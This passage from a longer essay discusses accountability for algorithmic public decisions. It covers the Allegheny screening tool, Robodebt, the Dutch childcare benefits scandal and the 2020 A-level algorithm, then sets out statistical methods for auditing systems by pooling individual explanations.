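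Pamuk classes Lazar's account as forensic because its tests are whether a system follows clear rules, has proper authorisation and avoids discrimination. Those tests suit officials who are applying existing law. But a new automated system can change who gains and who loses, much as a new budget or a change in welfare policy does, and Pamuk thinks citizens should be free to reject it for the same kinds of reasons. Britain's A-level algorithm, in Pamuk's view, would have passed Lazar's tests, yet the public condemned it for favouring private schools.

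This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also says that citizens need to know the value judgements built into a system because officials make them in the citizens' name. Lazar wants these judgements on the public record so that people can object to them, and says a community can withdraw the authority it has given. That is close to what Pamuk wants. Still, the distinction is useful in the case of the benefits agency. A court could ask whether managers had the legal power to lower the cut-off. Even if they did, voters could decide that 40,000 extra refusals a year was a bad policy.

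### Does reviewing cases produce "accountability theatre"?

A similar argument has developed over content moderation, in which online platforms remove or restrict users' posts. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek 2021) describes platforms moving from treating each post as a matter of individual right, which it calls "posts-as-trumps", to balancing interests across the system. Many regulators still imagine something like a court, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, compares this picture to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate with his thumb.

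Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that treating moderation like a court, and so giving users better notice, fuller reasons and more appeals, produces "accountability theatre". Platforms handle speech in bulk and make their most important decisions before any individual case, such as how confident a filter must be that a post is abusive before removing it. A successful appeal restores one post without changing the filter.

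Kate Klonick, whose work Douek had criticized, responded in 2023 with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But Klonick says that Douek built the "standard picture" from eight works, several of which already describe automated filters, outside pressure and difficult trade-offs. Klonick also sees no evidence that scholars, rather than journalists or the lawmakers themselves, led lawmakers to focus on individual posts.

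That part of the dispute is mostly about who deserves credit and blame. Klonick's more important point is that individual decisions are part of the system. When users report posts and human moderators review them, the results change what the automated filters block. If so, abolishing individual review would remove one way to find the system's mistakes. Douek could reply that the platform learns from appeals only if somebody looks for patterns in the results.

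Klonick also doubts Douek's remedies, which include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits under a government agency. Ethan Bernstein found that closer observation in a factory could lead people to hide their activities more skilfully, so extra reporting might make platforms better at appearing to comply. Pamuk's public hearings could have the same problem if officials learned to rehearse them. Klonick is most alarmed by the idea of giving a government agency the power to enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on citizens' speech. This worry doesn't easily apply to benefits decisions, which the government already makes.

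The stakes also differ. Lazar suggests focusing on the system when each decision matters little to the individual but the total effect is large. Many decisions about social media posts fit that description, but losing a month's income matters a lot to the individual, so Douek's argument is a weaker reason to neglect individual review in Ana's case.

### An open system in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a good test of whether publishing information is enough to make a system accountable, because the county has published so much about it. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the tool in August 2016. The DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* links to separate evaluations of how staff used the tool and of its effects, an outside ethics review, and the department's response to that review. The county also published a report on the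 tool's methods and, in *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), an appendix of data on the scores. Pamuk calls this openness "commendable and rare".

The tool applies only to reports that staff may choose not to investigate, such as those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when the report alleges physical or sexual abuse. Researchers could therefore use the abuse cases as a comparison group, because any change that also appeared in them was probably not caused by the tool.

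Their findings were broadly favourable. According to *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the tool did not increase the share of reported children whom the county investigated. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University, who led that evaluation, and his colleague Lea Prince conducted a second one, comparing about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that investigations rose by 2 percentage points. Staff investigated fewer children with low scores and more with high ones. The gap between Black and white children in case openings narrowed by 92 per cent, a statistically significant change. The gap also narrowed by 32 per cent for investigations and disappeared for removals from home, but neither of these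 changes was statistically significant.

The county presents two other studies as independent support. One is a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, where the racial gap in investigations halved. The other, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, used Allegheny data and found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 73 per cent. However, Pamuk describes an earlier version of that study as the work of the tool's designers.

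Other researchers were much more critical of the tool. Pamuk cites a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who argued that the tool's predictions contained racial disparities and that these did less harm only because call screeners distrusted the predictions. Virginia Eubanks argued in a 2018 book that the tool discriminates against poor families and those who have already had contact with the child welfare system.

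Some of these findings can be true together. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool and its accompanying policies. Cheng and colleagues examined the tool's recommendations and how staff responded to them. Racial gaps could have narrowed after 2016 even if they would have been too wide had screeners followed every score. Which comparison matters depends partly on whether the county expects its staff to keep disagreeing with the tool. Changes to the tool and a pandemic during the second period also complicated the evaluation, and the county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons.

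More data might settle some of this, but not what the tool should predict. In 2017 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that the score estimated the likelihood of either another report about the child or a removal from home. By 2019, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* described a model that predicts placement in foster care. The county's website now says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is different from placement in foster care, because a child may suffer harm that nobody notices, and officials may remove a child who would have been safe at home. A model trained on placements learns partly from the department's past behaviour, and families who have had more contact with public services have more records for it to use.

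Parents don't need to know any statistics to argue about whether placement is a fair substitute for harm. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended such choices in a public forum that reached the families most affected. The county did consult the community before it introduced the tool, but the later debate relied on regression models and data that few residents could use, and it mostly involved academics. Researchers could study the distribution of scores across the county, but parents could not use their own cases to join the debate. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families and their lawyers could not learn their scores.

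The tool remains part of the county's intake process, where staff make more than 80 decisions a day, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties. In the most recent challenge, a federal judge refused in spring 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR (2026), a campaign group that opposes unnecessary removals, reports their lawyers' claim that a caseworker told the family, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The lawsuit names only people as defendants, and the court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. Under President Biden, the Justice Department was also looking into how the tool treats disabled people. NCCPR doubts that inquiry is still open but doesn't know.

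### When the public is satisfied and one person is wronged

Suppose the benefits agency did everything Pamuk asks: it published its refusal rates, explained the lower cut-off to parliament and admitted that 3 per cent of its refusals were mistakes. Parliament might reasonably accept this, especially if caseworkers had made more mistakes without the model. But 3 per cent of 120,000 refusals is 3,600 people, all legally entitled to the money. If Ana is one of them because of a mistake in her address history, an average error rate, however low, does not resolve her complaint.

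Majorities may also knowingly accept a burden that falls on other people. The agency could say openly that its formula is hardest on people who move often and have irregular work, and voters with permanent jobs and mortgages might be content with that. The foreign students subject to the State Department's policy cannot vote in US elections. Officials could defend the policy in detail and persuade most voters, then still cancel a student's visa because of a post someone else wrote.

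The forensic standards that Pamuk finds too narrow have an advantage here, because a student can rely on a legal right without first persuading a majority to care about her. Lazar also holds that people who face an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence. Vredenburgh's argument supports individual protections too, since each person has an interest in speaking up for herself that others can't give up on her behalf. Pamuk doesn't deny any of this and treats political accountability as a supplement to challenges in court.

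Defending a system to the public therefore doesn't fulfil an institution's obligations to the individuals it makes decisions about. In Allegheny County, a family would still have a claim to see its score and the records used to produce it, even if every evaluator agreed that the tool had made the system fairer.

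## How have system-wide failures stayed hidden behind individual cases?

Suppose some of the 3,600 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses each year win their cases at a tribunal. The agency pays them what it owes and keeps using the same formula for everyone else. The Australian government did much the same for more than two and a half years, while members of its own tribunal repeatedly told it that it had not proved the debts it was collecting.

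That scheme, known as Robodebt, raised false debts against about half a million people. A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits also went on for years. In England, by contrast, ministers abandoned the A-level grading algorithm four days after pupils received their results.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Many Australians who receive welfare payments must report their earnings every fortnight, because the payment falls as earnings rise. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual earnings employers had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly across the period, worked out what it should have paid, and demanded the difference.

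Suppose that Mia, a student, receives A$500 a fortnight from July to December and truthfully reports no earnings. In January she stops claiming and takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, which her employer declares for the whole tax year. The department divides this by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the calculation continues as follows:

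- correct payment per fortnight, according to the department: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100
- overpayment: 13 fortnights × A$400 = A$5,200
- total with a 10 per cent penalty: A$5,720

Mia owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging was also unlawful, because the legislation based payments on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

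Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials dealt with it by leaving the word "averaging" out of their proposal to cabinet and falsely stating that the way they assessed income would not change.

Staff had previously compared the two sets of records, picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, and contacted the recipients and, if necessary, their employers. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the debts themselves.

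The letters asked people to go online and confirm or correct their employer's figure. Staff had deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number. Mia might well have confirmed the A$26,000, since she had earned it, and the department would not have warned her that it was about to average the figure. The debt notice that followed did not explain the calculation. To prove the debt wrong, she might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

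### What happened when people won

People could challenge a debt within the department and then at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal's first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022, 431 first-tier decisions questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt, and about 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case.

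Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of these decisions in March 2017. He had asked the department to answer several legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and the written submission it sent did not address two of his questions. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and set aside the department's decision.

The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. If Carney had made no legal error, the department had no good reason to keep averaging incomes. But it treated his ruling, and others like it, as applying only to the debt of the person who had appealed. It followed the tribunal's instructions for that person, usually by looking for better evidence of their earnings, and kept averaging incomes for everyone else. It justified this partly by noting that some tribunal members still accepted averaging.

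An appeal would have taken a case to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. Kyrou quotes an internal recommendation from May 2018 not to appeal, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's finding that the lack of appeals had "shielded" the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, from bad publicity.

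Some officials understood that a ruling about one debt could affect the rest. Elizabeth Bundy ran the Department of Human Services' internal reviews, and the Goulburn Post reports that a colleague of hers warned in an email that failing to appeal a decision that cancelled a debt would "open up Pandora's box". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Bundy told the inquiry she had never read the key ruling. She also said that staff could not read all of the roughly 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

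The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to consider relevant tribunal decisions, and an agreement between the two departments required Human Services to pass on those that raised significant legal problems. But Human Services did not refer a ruling against averaging until mid-2018, and the Commission found that the head of Social Services had not been told about the adverse decisions.

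Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the faulty debts reached the tribunal. Before that stage, a person who found the right payslips could clear the debt without anyone asking whether averaging was lawful.

Even counting the tribunal cases afterwards was difficult, because the department had not labelled them as Robodebt cases. Commission staff had to search debt files by hand for people who had supposedly earned the same amount every fortnight. Carney reports that nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review and failed.

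### Why publicity didn't stop Robodebt

By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister the previous month to explain why averaging produced wrong figures. So the public knew about the fault within months, but not that tribunal members were ruling against the method. Ministers continued to insist that the scheme was sound.

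In April 2017 a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, supported them by concluding that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. He had asked whether the system was legal, and officials had given him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed them, they also gave him the unfavourable advice from 2014, with a false account of how they had since fixed the problem.

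He raised the issue again in a draft report in early 2019. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the head of Human Services wrote to him that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain", and he then deleted the section on legality. By then the Department of Social Services had held an outside law firm's draft opinion that averaging was unlawful for about seven months. The department paid the firm's invoice but never asked for a final version.

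Two women finally forced the government to address the legality of averaging by going to the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt of the first, Ms Masterton, to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato filed the second case in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed the person's income had been steady. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and settled Amato's case with a court declaration that such data were not enough to prove a debt.

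That was 38 months after the full launch and 32 months after Carney's ruling. Carney puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of these people and cancelled other debts. In June 2026, more than six years after the policy ended, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

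Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive an allowance that covers part of the cost and must pay the rest themselves. For years the tax office took an all-or-nothing approach to parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. If a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered €8,500, parents who could prove only €1,300 of their €1,500 share might have to repay the entire €8,500. A proportional reduction for the missing €200 would have been €170.

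The tax office based that rule on the legislation, not on a computer model, and the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld it. Parents who appealed therefore usually lost, however small the mistake in their paperwork. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and held that the tax office could reduce the allowance in proportion.

The tax office used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff would check. An official then examined the application and decided whether to pay the original amount, change it or refuse. So a family with a high score could keep its allowance if its papers satisfied the official, and a family that the model never selected could still lose all of it.

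The model made some families more likely to face a check. Its indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which can reveal that an adult has recently moved to the country. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, report that the system disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some parents who challenged decisions learned only that officials could not see what information the algorithm had used.

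But officials also discriminated without the model. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report on the tax office's use of nationality, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found unlawful and discriminatory processing both in the model and in investigations into organised fraud. In the case that first drew attention to the scandal, staff stopped payments to families in 2014 because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Staff treated the whole group as suspect before establishing what any one family had done.

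A pattern was also easier to see because the families shared an agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took on many of their cases and could compare them. The national ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of the families and criticised it in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It blamed the tax office, but also parliament for passing harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Busuioc and colleagues describe bankruptcies, lasting damage to mental health and children taken into foster care.

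The role of nationality took longer to establish. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, complained that the tax office had repeatedly misled the authority's investigators. The authority imposed a fine in November 2021, 16 months after the tax office had stopped using the model (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). That month, Leijten was still asking why the government had not volunteered more information about how the model worked. The Dutch finance ministry replied with an explanatory letter (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), but its letters to parliament did not specifically discuss the age of the citizen service number until later.

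### Four days in August

Schools ranked their pupils for the 2020 A-level algorithm and also estimated each pupil's grade. For larger classes, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, ignored the estimates. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for differences in pupils' earlier exam performance, and distributed the resulting grades in rank order. If this produced one A* for a class of 20, the second-ranked pupil could not get an A*, however good her work was.

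Ofqual used teachers' estimates when a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, because past results were a poor guide for such small groups. But the estimates tended to be generous, and private schools had more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

Ofqual consulted the public on its general approach in April and explained the main steps before results day. In July the House of Commons education committee urged Ofqual to publish the full model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual published the technical details in a report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day pupils received their grades.

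About 280,000 grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Pupils could compare grades with their classmates, and teachers could look at the results of a whole class. Newspapers had the national figures for each type of school that same day. Ministers gave way on 17 August, before the appeals system could have dealt with many individual cases, and let pupils have their teachers' estimates if these were higher.

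Months before August, Ofqual had announced that it wanted to limit grade inflation, which is the kind of official aim that Pamuk considers so useful to the public. But the government withdrew the algorithm only after people saw who had lost out. The replacement was not obviously fair either, because the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, which made it harder to compare these pupils with those from other years.

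### Why one failure ended so much sooner

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | A-level grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people learned about their case** | The amount of the debt, but not how the department calculated it | That they had to repay, often without a clear reason | Their grade, which they could compare with their teachers' estimate |
| **What individual challenges achieved** | Corrections to single debts | Very little before October 2019 | Almost nothing before the reversal |
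| **What brought the fault into the open** | Press reports, then two court cases that exposed the illegality | A lawyer, an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Comparison of results across the country |
| **Time until the policy changed** | 38 months from the full launch | About five years from the Eindhoven case | Four days from results day |
| **People affected** | 526,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Pupils who received about 280,000 lowered grades |

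The A-level results arrived all at once, in grades that everyone understood. Robodebt letters went out over several years to people who mostly didn't know one another, and a debt of A$5,720 looks unrelated to one of A$900 even if the same faulty calculation produced both. The Eindhoven families were an exception among the Dutch parents because one lawyer could see so many of their files.

Timing and comparison can't fully explain the different outcomes, though. By January 2017 Australians had many cases to compare, but their government refused to back down. It had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, whereas restoring A-level grades required no refunds. The pupils' families included many voters whom ministers did not want to offend, and universities were about to fill their places. Scotland had abandoned its own version of the grading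 algorithm two days before the English results came out. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of these pressures from that of everyone receiving results on the same day.

Publishing the tribunal's decisions would probably have helped in Australia. Applicants could have cited earlier rulings against averaging, and journalists could have reported that the department kept losing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions, and a 2024 law now requires it, alongside new procedures for turning complaints into wider inquiries. In the Netherlands, however, publication helped to spread the problem. Until October 2019, the Council of State told lower courts and officials in its published judgments that the all-or-nothing rule was correct, and officials had a clear duty to follow these rulings against the parents.

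Models that nobody could understand also don't explain these failures. Robodebt relied on division, and people wrote the A-level algorithm by hand. Busuioc and colleagues describe the Dutch model as a "learning algorithm", but its indicators included a yes-or-no question about nationality, and officials could have explained the repayment rule in a sentence. Complex models might make such failures harder to find, but these cases provide no evidence either way, and they can't show how many similar failures remain undiscovered.

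These cases also don't prove that individual explanations are useless for finding system faults, because most of the people affected never received a proper one. If Mia's debt notice had explained that the department had divided her annual earnings by 26, she could have seen at once what was wrong, and so could anyone else who earned money for only part of the year. The department used the same faulty step to calculate every averaged debt. Similarly, one honest letter to a Dutch parent could have revealed that the tax office was reclaiming €8,500 over a missing €200.

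In the biased Dutch checks, a mother who received a full account of her risk score might have learned that her nationality had raised it, but not how much more often the tax office checked families like hers, or whether those checks found more mistakes.

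## What can be learned by pooling many individual explanations?

Other people could deliberately create the advantage that the Eindhoven families' lawyer had. For example, a welfare charity could ask the benefits agency's applicants for copies of their letters. It would then have pooled explanations, meaning individual explanations from many people that someone analyses together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports from the people who deal with an AI system should be a normal part of evaluating it once it is in use.

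The charity could learn some things from only two letters. If the cut-off is 75 in a letter from February and 70 in one from April, the charity knows that managers have lowered it. But the charity would need thousands of decisions to find out whether the agency is refusing more people from a particular group.

### How many decisions does it take to detect a change?

Suppose the agency refused 10 per cent of single parents last year and refuses 12 per cent this year. The charity can't rely on two small samples, because refusal rates go up and down by chance. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed (the significance level) and detects a real change of the expected size 80 per cent of the time (the power). To meet both standards, the charity needs roughly this many decisions from each year:

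n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12:

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

The charity therefore needs about 3,800 decisions from each year, and each applicant has only one. To detect a rise half as large, from 10 to 11 per cent, it would need about 14,700. It would also need more if it had no particular group in mind and had to test many. Testing 20 groups at the 5 per cent level would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed, and guarding against that raises the requirement from 3,800 to about 7,300 decisions per group from each year.

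The agency could easily run the test itself. If single parents make 5 per cent of its million applications a year, it records 3,800 decisions about them every four weeks. A charity that received one in fifty of those decisions would need nearly four years to collect a sample that size. If the agency used a learned model and retrained it every three months, a schedule experts endorsed for Canada's visa system, each of the charity's samples would mix decisions from about 15 versions of the model.

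### The missing denominator

This calculation assumes that the charity receives a random sample of decisions, including approvals. But the people who have explanations to send in are mostly those the agency refused.

Suppose the charity somehow obtained every refusal letter that the agency sent to single parents, and counted 384 in one four-week period and 461 in a later one. The agency may have raised its refusal rate from 10 to 12 per cent of 3,840 applicants. Or it may have kept refusing 10 per cent while the number of applicants rose to 4,610. The letters could be identical in both cases. A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of applications, and the letters supply only the refusals. (The EU's public database of online platforms' reasons for restricting posts has a similar gap, because it omits the posts that platforms left alone.)

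Refusal letters can't show the override rate either, because when a caseworker reverses a refusal, the agency pays the applicant and sends no refusal letter.

The charity could calculate the rate only if it had every refusal letter and the agency published the number of applications from single parents. With an incomplete collection, it can still learn something about unequal treatment. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose 15 per cent of all applicants live in the region where the agency refuses 20 per cent, and 25 per cent of the charity's letters come from there. Dividing 25 by 15 gives 1.67, so applicants in that region are 1.67 times as likely to be refused as the average applicant. The agency's real refusal rates, 20 per cent there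 and 12 per cent nationally, give the same ratio, but the charity doesn't need to know them to find it.

This works only if refused applicants are equally likely to send in their letters wherever they live. If a local newspaper had promoted the charity's appeal, the region would supply too many letters for a reason that has nothing to do with the agency. Dai and colleagues allow for this with a simple inequality:

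true relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Here β is the ratio the charity found, and b is the most the group could be over-reporting compared with the average. If the charity assumes that people in the region are at most 25 per cent more likely than average to report a refusal, the true relative risk is at least 1.67 ÷ 1.25, or 1.33. The charity must get the 25 per cent figure from a source other than the letters. The method also misses any change that affects every group equally. If the lower cut-off raised refusals by half in every region, each region's share of the letters would stay the same.

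Dai and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage records from 2019, simulating which refused applicants would complain. They looked for groups in which lenders often refused people whose debts were low relative to their income. When people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the test they favour flagged its first group after an average of 638 reports, and that group's risk was 1.7 times the average. A stricter threshold, which allows for more uneven reporting, raised the number of reports needed to about 16,400. When people with the worst finances complained most, the groups that a faster but less cautious test flagged at one threshold had on average only 1.05 times the normal risk.

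They also used real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Their test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. They took the make-up of the vaccinated population from separate government data, because the reports did not contain it.

### The bouncer problem

So far the charity has assumed that the letters are true. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a hypothetical bouncer who turns a man away from a club because of his skin colour but tells him the reason is his white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so the explanation fits everything he can see.

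Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one person with one explanation can never detect that a company has explained a different model from the one it used. The company can make its decision with a discriminatory model, then find and explain a harmless one that gives that person the same result. Such a model is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the facts the company is forbidden to use give any particular person the result they received.

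The lie is riskier when people compare their experiences. If the man sees the bouncer let in someone else with white shoes, he knows the shoes can't be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan define an "incoherent pair" as two people who match on every permitted fact but receive different results. They prove that such a pair is possible if and only if the model uses a forbidden fact.

Finding one may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, and treated four facts as ones the bank wanted to hide: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. When they swapped these facts between customers and left everything else alone, the predicted credit risk changed in 4.25 per cent of cases. At that rate, an investigator would need to test about 107 pairs to be 99 per cent sure of finding an incoherent one. (Le Merrer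 and Trédan give 160, which corresponds to 99.9 per cent.)

They could invent customers to test, but the charity would need two real applicants with the same moves, missing payslips and earlier claims, one of whom the agency had paid. The missing approvals are therefore a problem here too. Even such a pair wouldn't prove discrimination, because the agency might have changed its cut-off between the two decisions or a caseworker might have overridden one of them. The list of scores that the expert proposed in CK's case would avoid the problem of a changed cut-off, because the same rule produced all the scores. If the charity finds no incoherent pair, the agency may be honest or the charity may have too few letters.

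### How much data it takes to check explanations

A contradiction can show that something is wrong, but not how often the agency's explanations are false. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an auditor or a group of users would need to estimate that rate.

In their set-up, each explanation has a region and a simple rule that should hold inside it. Ana's letter might say that the agency refuses anyone with at least two moves, two months without payslips and one earlier claim. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is that they are refused. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, but has no other access to the model. An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region for which the model's decision differs from the rule's. The auditor wants to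 estimate what share of explanations have a local loss above some limit, such as 10 per cent.

A pool of refusal letters is no use for testing Ana's explanation. The explanation would be false if the agency had paid many people who fit the description, but those people would have no refusal letters to send.

With a proper random sample, the difficulty of checking explanations depends on the smallest share of all cases that any explanation covers, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality. If every explanation covers at least 3 per cent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 or more people for each, which may be enough for a rough check. If an explanation covers one applicant in 100,000, the auditor needs about three million cases to find 30.

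Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no cleverer method can avoid this problem in general. Write λ for locality and ε for the larger of the two errors that the auditor will tolerate, one in the limit on local loss and one in the final estimate. Whatever method the auditor uses, some model and set of explanations will make it fail at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

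c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, in line with

1 ÷ ε₂² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

where γ is the limit on local loss, ε₁ is the tolerated error in that limit and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the final estimate. When the tolerated errors are small, both formulas mean that if the regions are ten times smaller, the auditor needs about ten times as many cases.

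The region that an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model uses many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which every case is a point on one of three nested spheres. The model gives one result on the middle sphere and the opposite result on the other two. Each explanation consists of a ball around a case and a flat boundary meant to separate the two results inside the ball. For a case on the outer sphere, the explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or cover no more than 3^(1 − d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs.

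That limit is one case in nine with three inputs, one in 19,683 with ten, and less than one in a billion (3⁻¹⁹) with 20. At a million decisions a year, the benefits agency would need more than 1,100 years to expect one case inside the ball.

Nobody has shown that benefit claims are arranged like spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers also have tiny regions, but they did not measure those regions. They accept that auditors can check explanations with large regions when the data are tables with few columns. The agency's three-input formula fits that description well. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports their negative finding for explanations that give a single result for a small region.

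For more complex systems, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even an explanation that passes their test can still mislead people in some way other than failing to match the model.

### When an explanation adds nothing to the decision

A true explanation may still give its reader no information about how the system treats anyone else. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) considers all the models that the reader thinks possible and that would have produced the reader's own result. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how those models could treat other people. More exactly, there must be a nonzero chance that, for a random sample of cases, the explanation rules out at least one pattern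 of results that those models allowed.

Suppose Ana learns that one more payslip would have got her the benefit. If she knows that the score is a sum of weighted facts, she can conclude that missing payslips raise everyone's score. If she knows nothing about the model's form, she has learned only that an applicant with her history and one more payslip would have got the benefit. An extra payslip might make a refusal more likely for someone who has moved three times.

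Günther and colleagues prove that several popular kinds of explanation can be uninformative unless the reader knows a limit on the model's complexity. For example, a decision tree reaches a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the number of questions is unlimited, a counterfactual that just gives some case with a different result is uninformative. It becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree uses at most, say, five questions to reach a result. The same is true of SHAP, a widely used method that divides a model's score among its inputs. A counterfactual is informative even for very complex trees if it is guaranteed to be the closest case with a different result, because every closer case must then have the same result as the reader's. The search methods that organisations use don't guarantee this.

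Pooling explanations doesn't solve the problem. A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation in a tiny area around the case it explains and do anything elsewhere, so a thousand explanations restrict the model in only a thousand tiny areas. Günther and colleagues show that their main negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

This standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a large pool might make probable. The decisions in the pool are still evidence, since the theorem is about what the explanations add to them. Telling people how complex the model is, which is a fact about the whole system, is the way to make the explanations useful. The agency could improve every letter it sends by publishing the general form of its formula once.

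### Rebuilding the model

When a model is simple, a few explanations can reveal nearly all of it. Suppose the agency's letters give each applicant's score and the three facts behind it, but not the weights. If the charity correctly guesses that the score is a starting number plus some points for each fact, it has four unknown numbers to find. These four refusals are enough:

| Applicant | Moves | Months without payslips | Earlier claims | Score |
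|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| Dora | 3 | 2 | 0 | 76 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 0 | 74 |
| Farah | 4 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

The only solution that fits is the agency's real formula, with a starting score of 40 and weights of 8, 6 and 4. If a fifth applicant scores 15 points more than this formula predicts, the charity knows the formula is incomplete. The missing part could be a penalty for having no fixed address, which there would be no reason to mention in Ana's letter.

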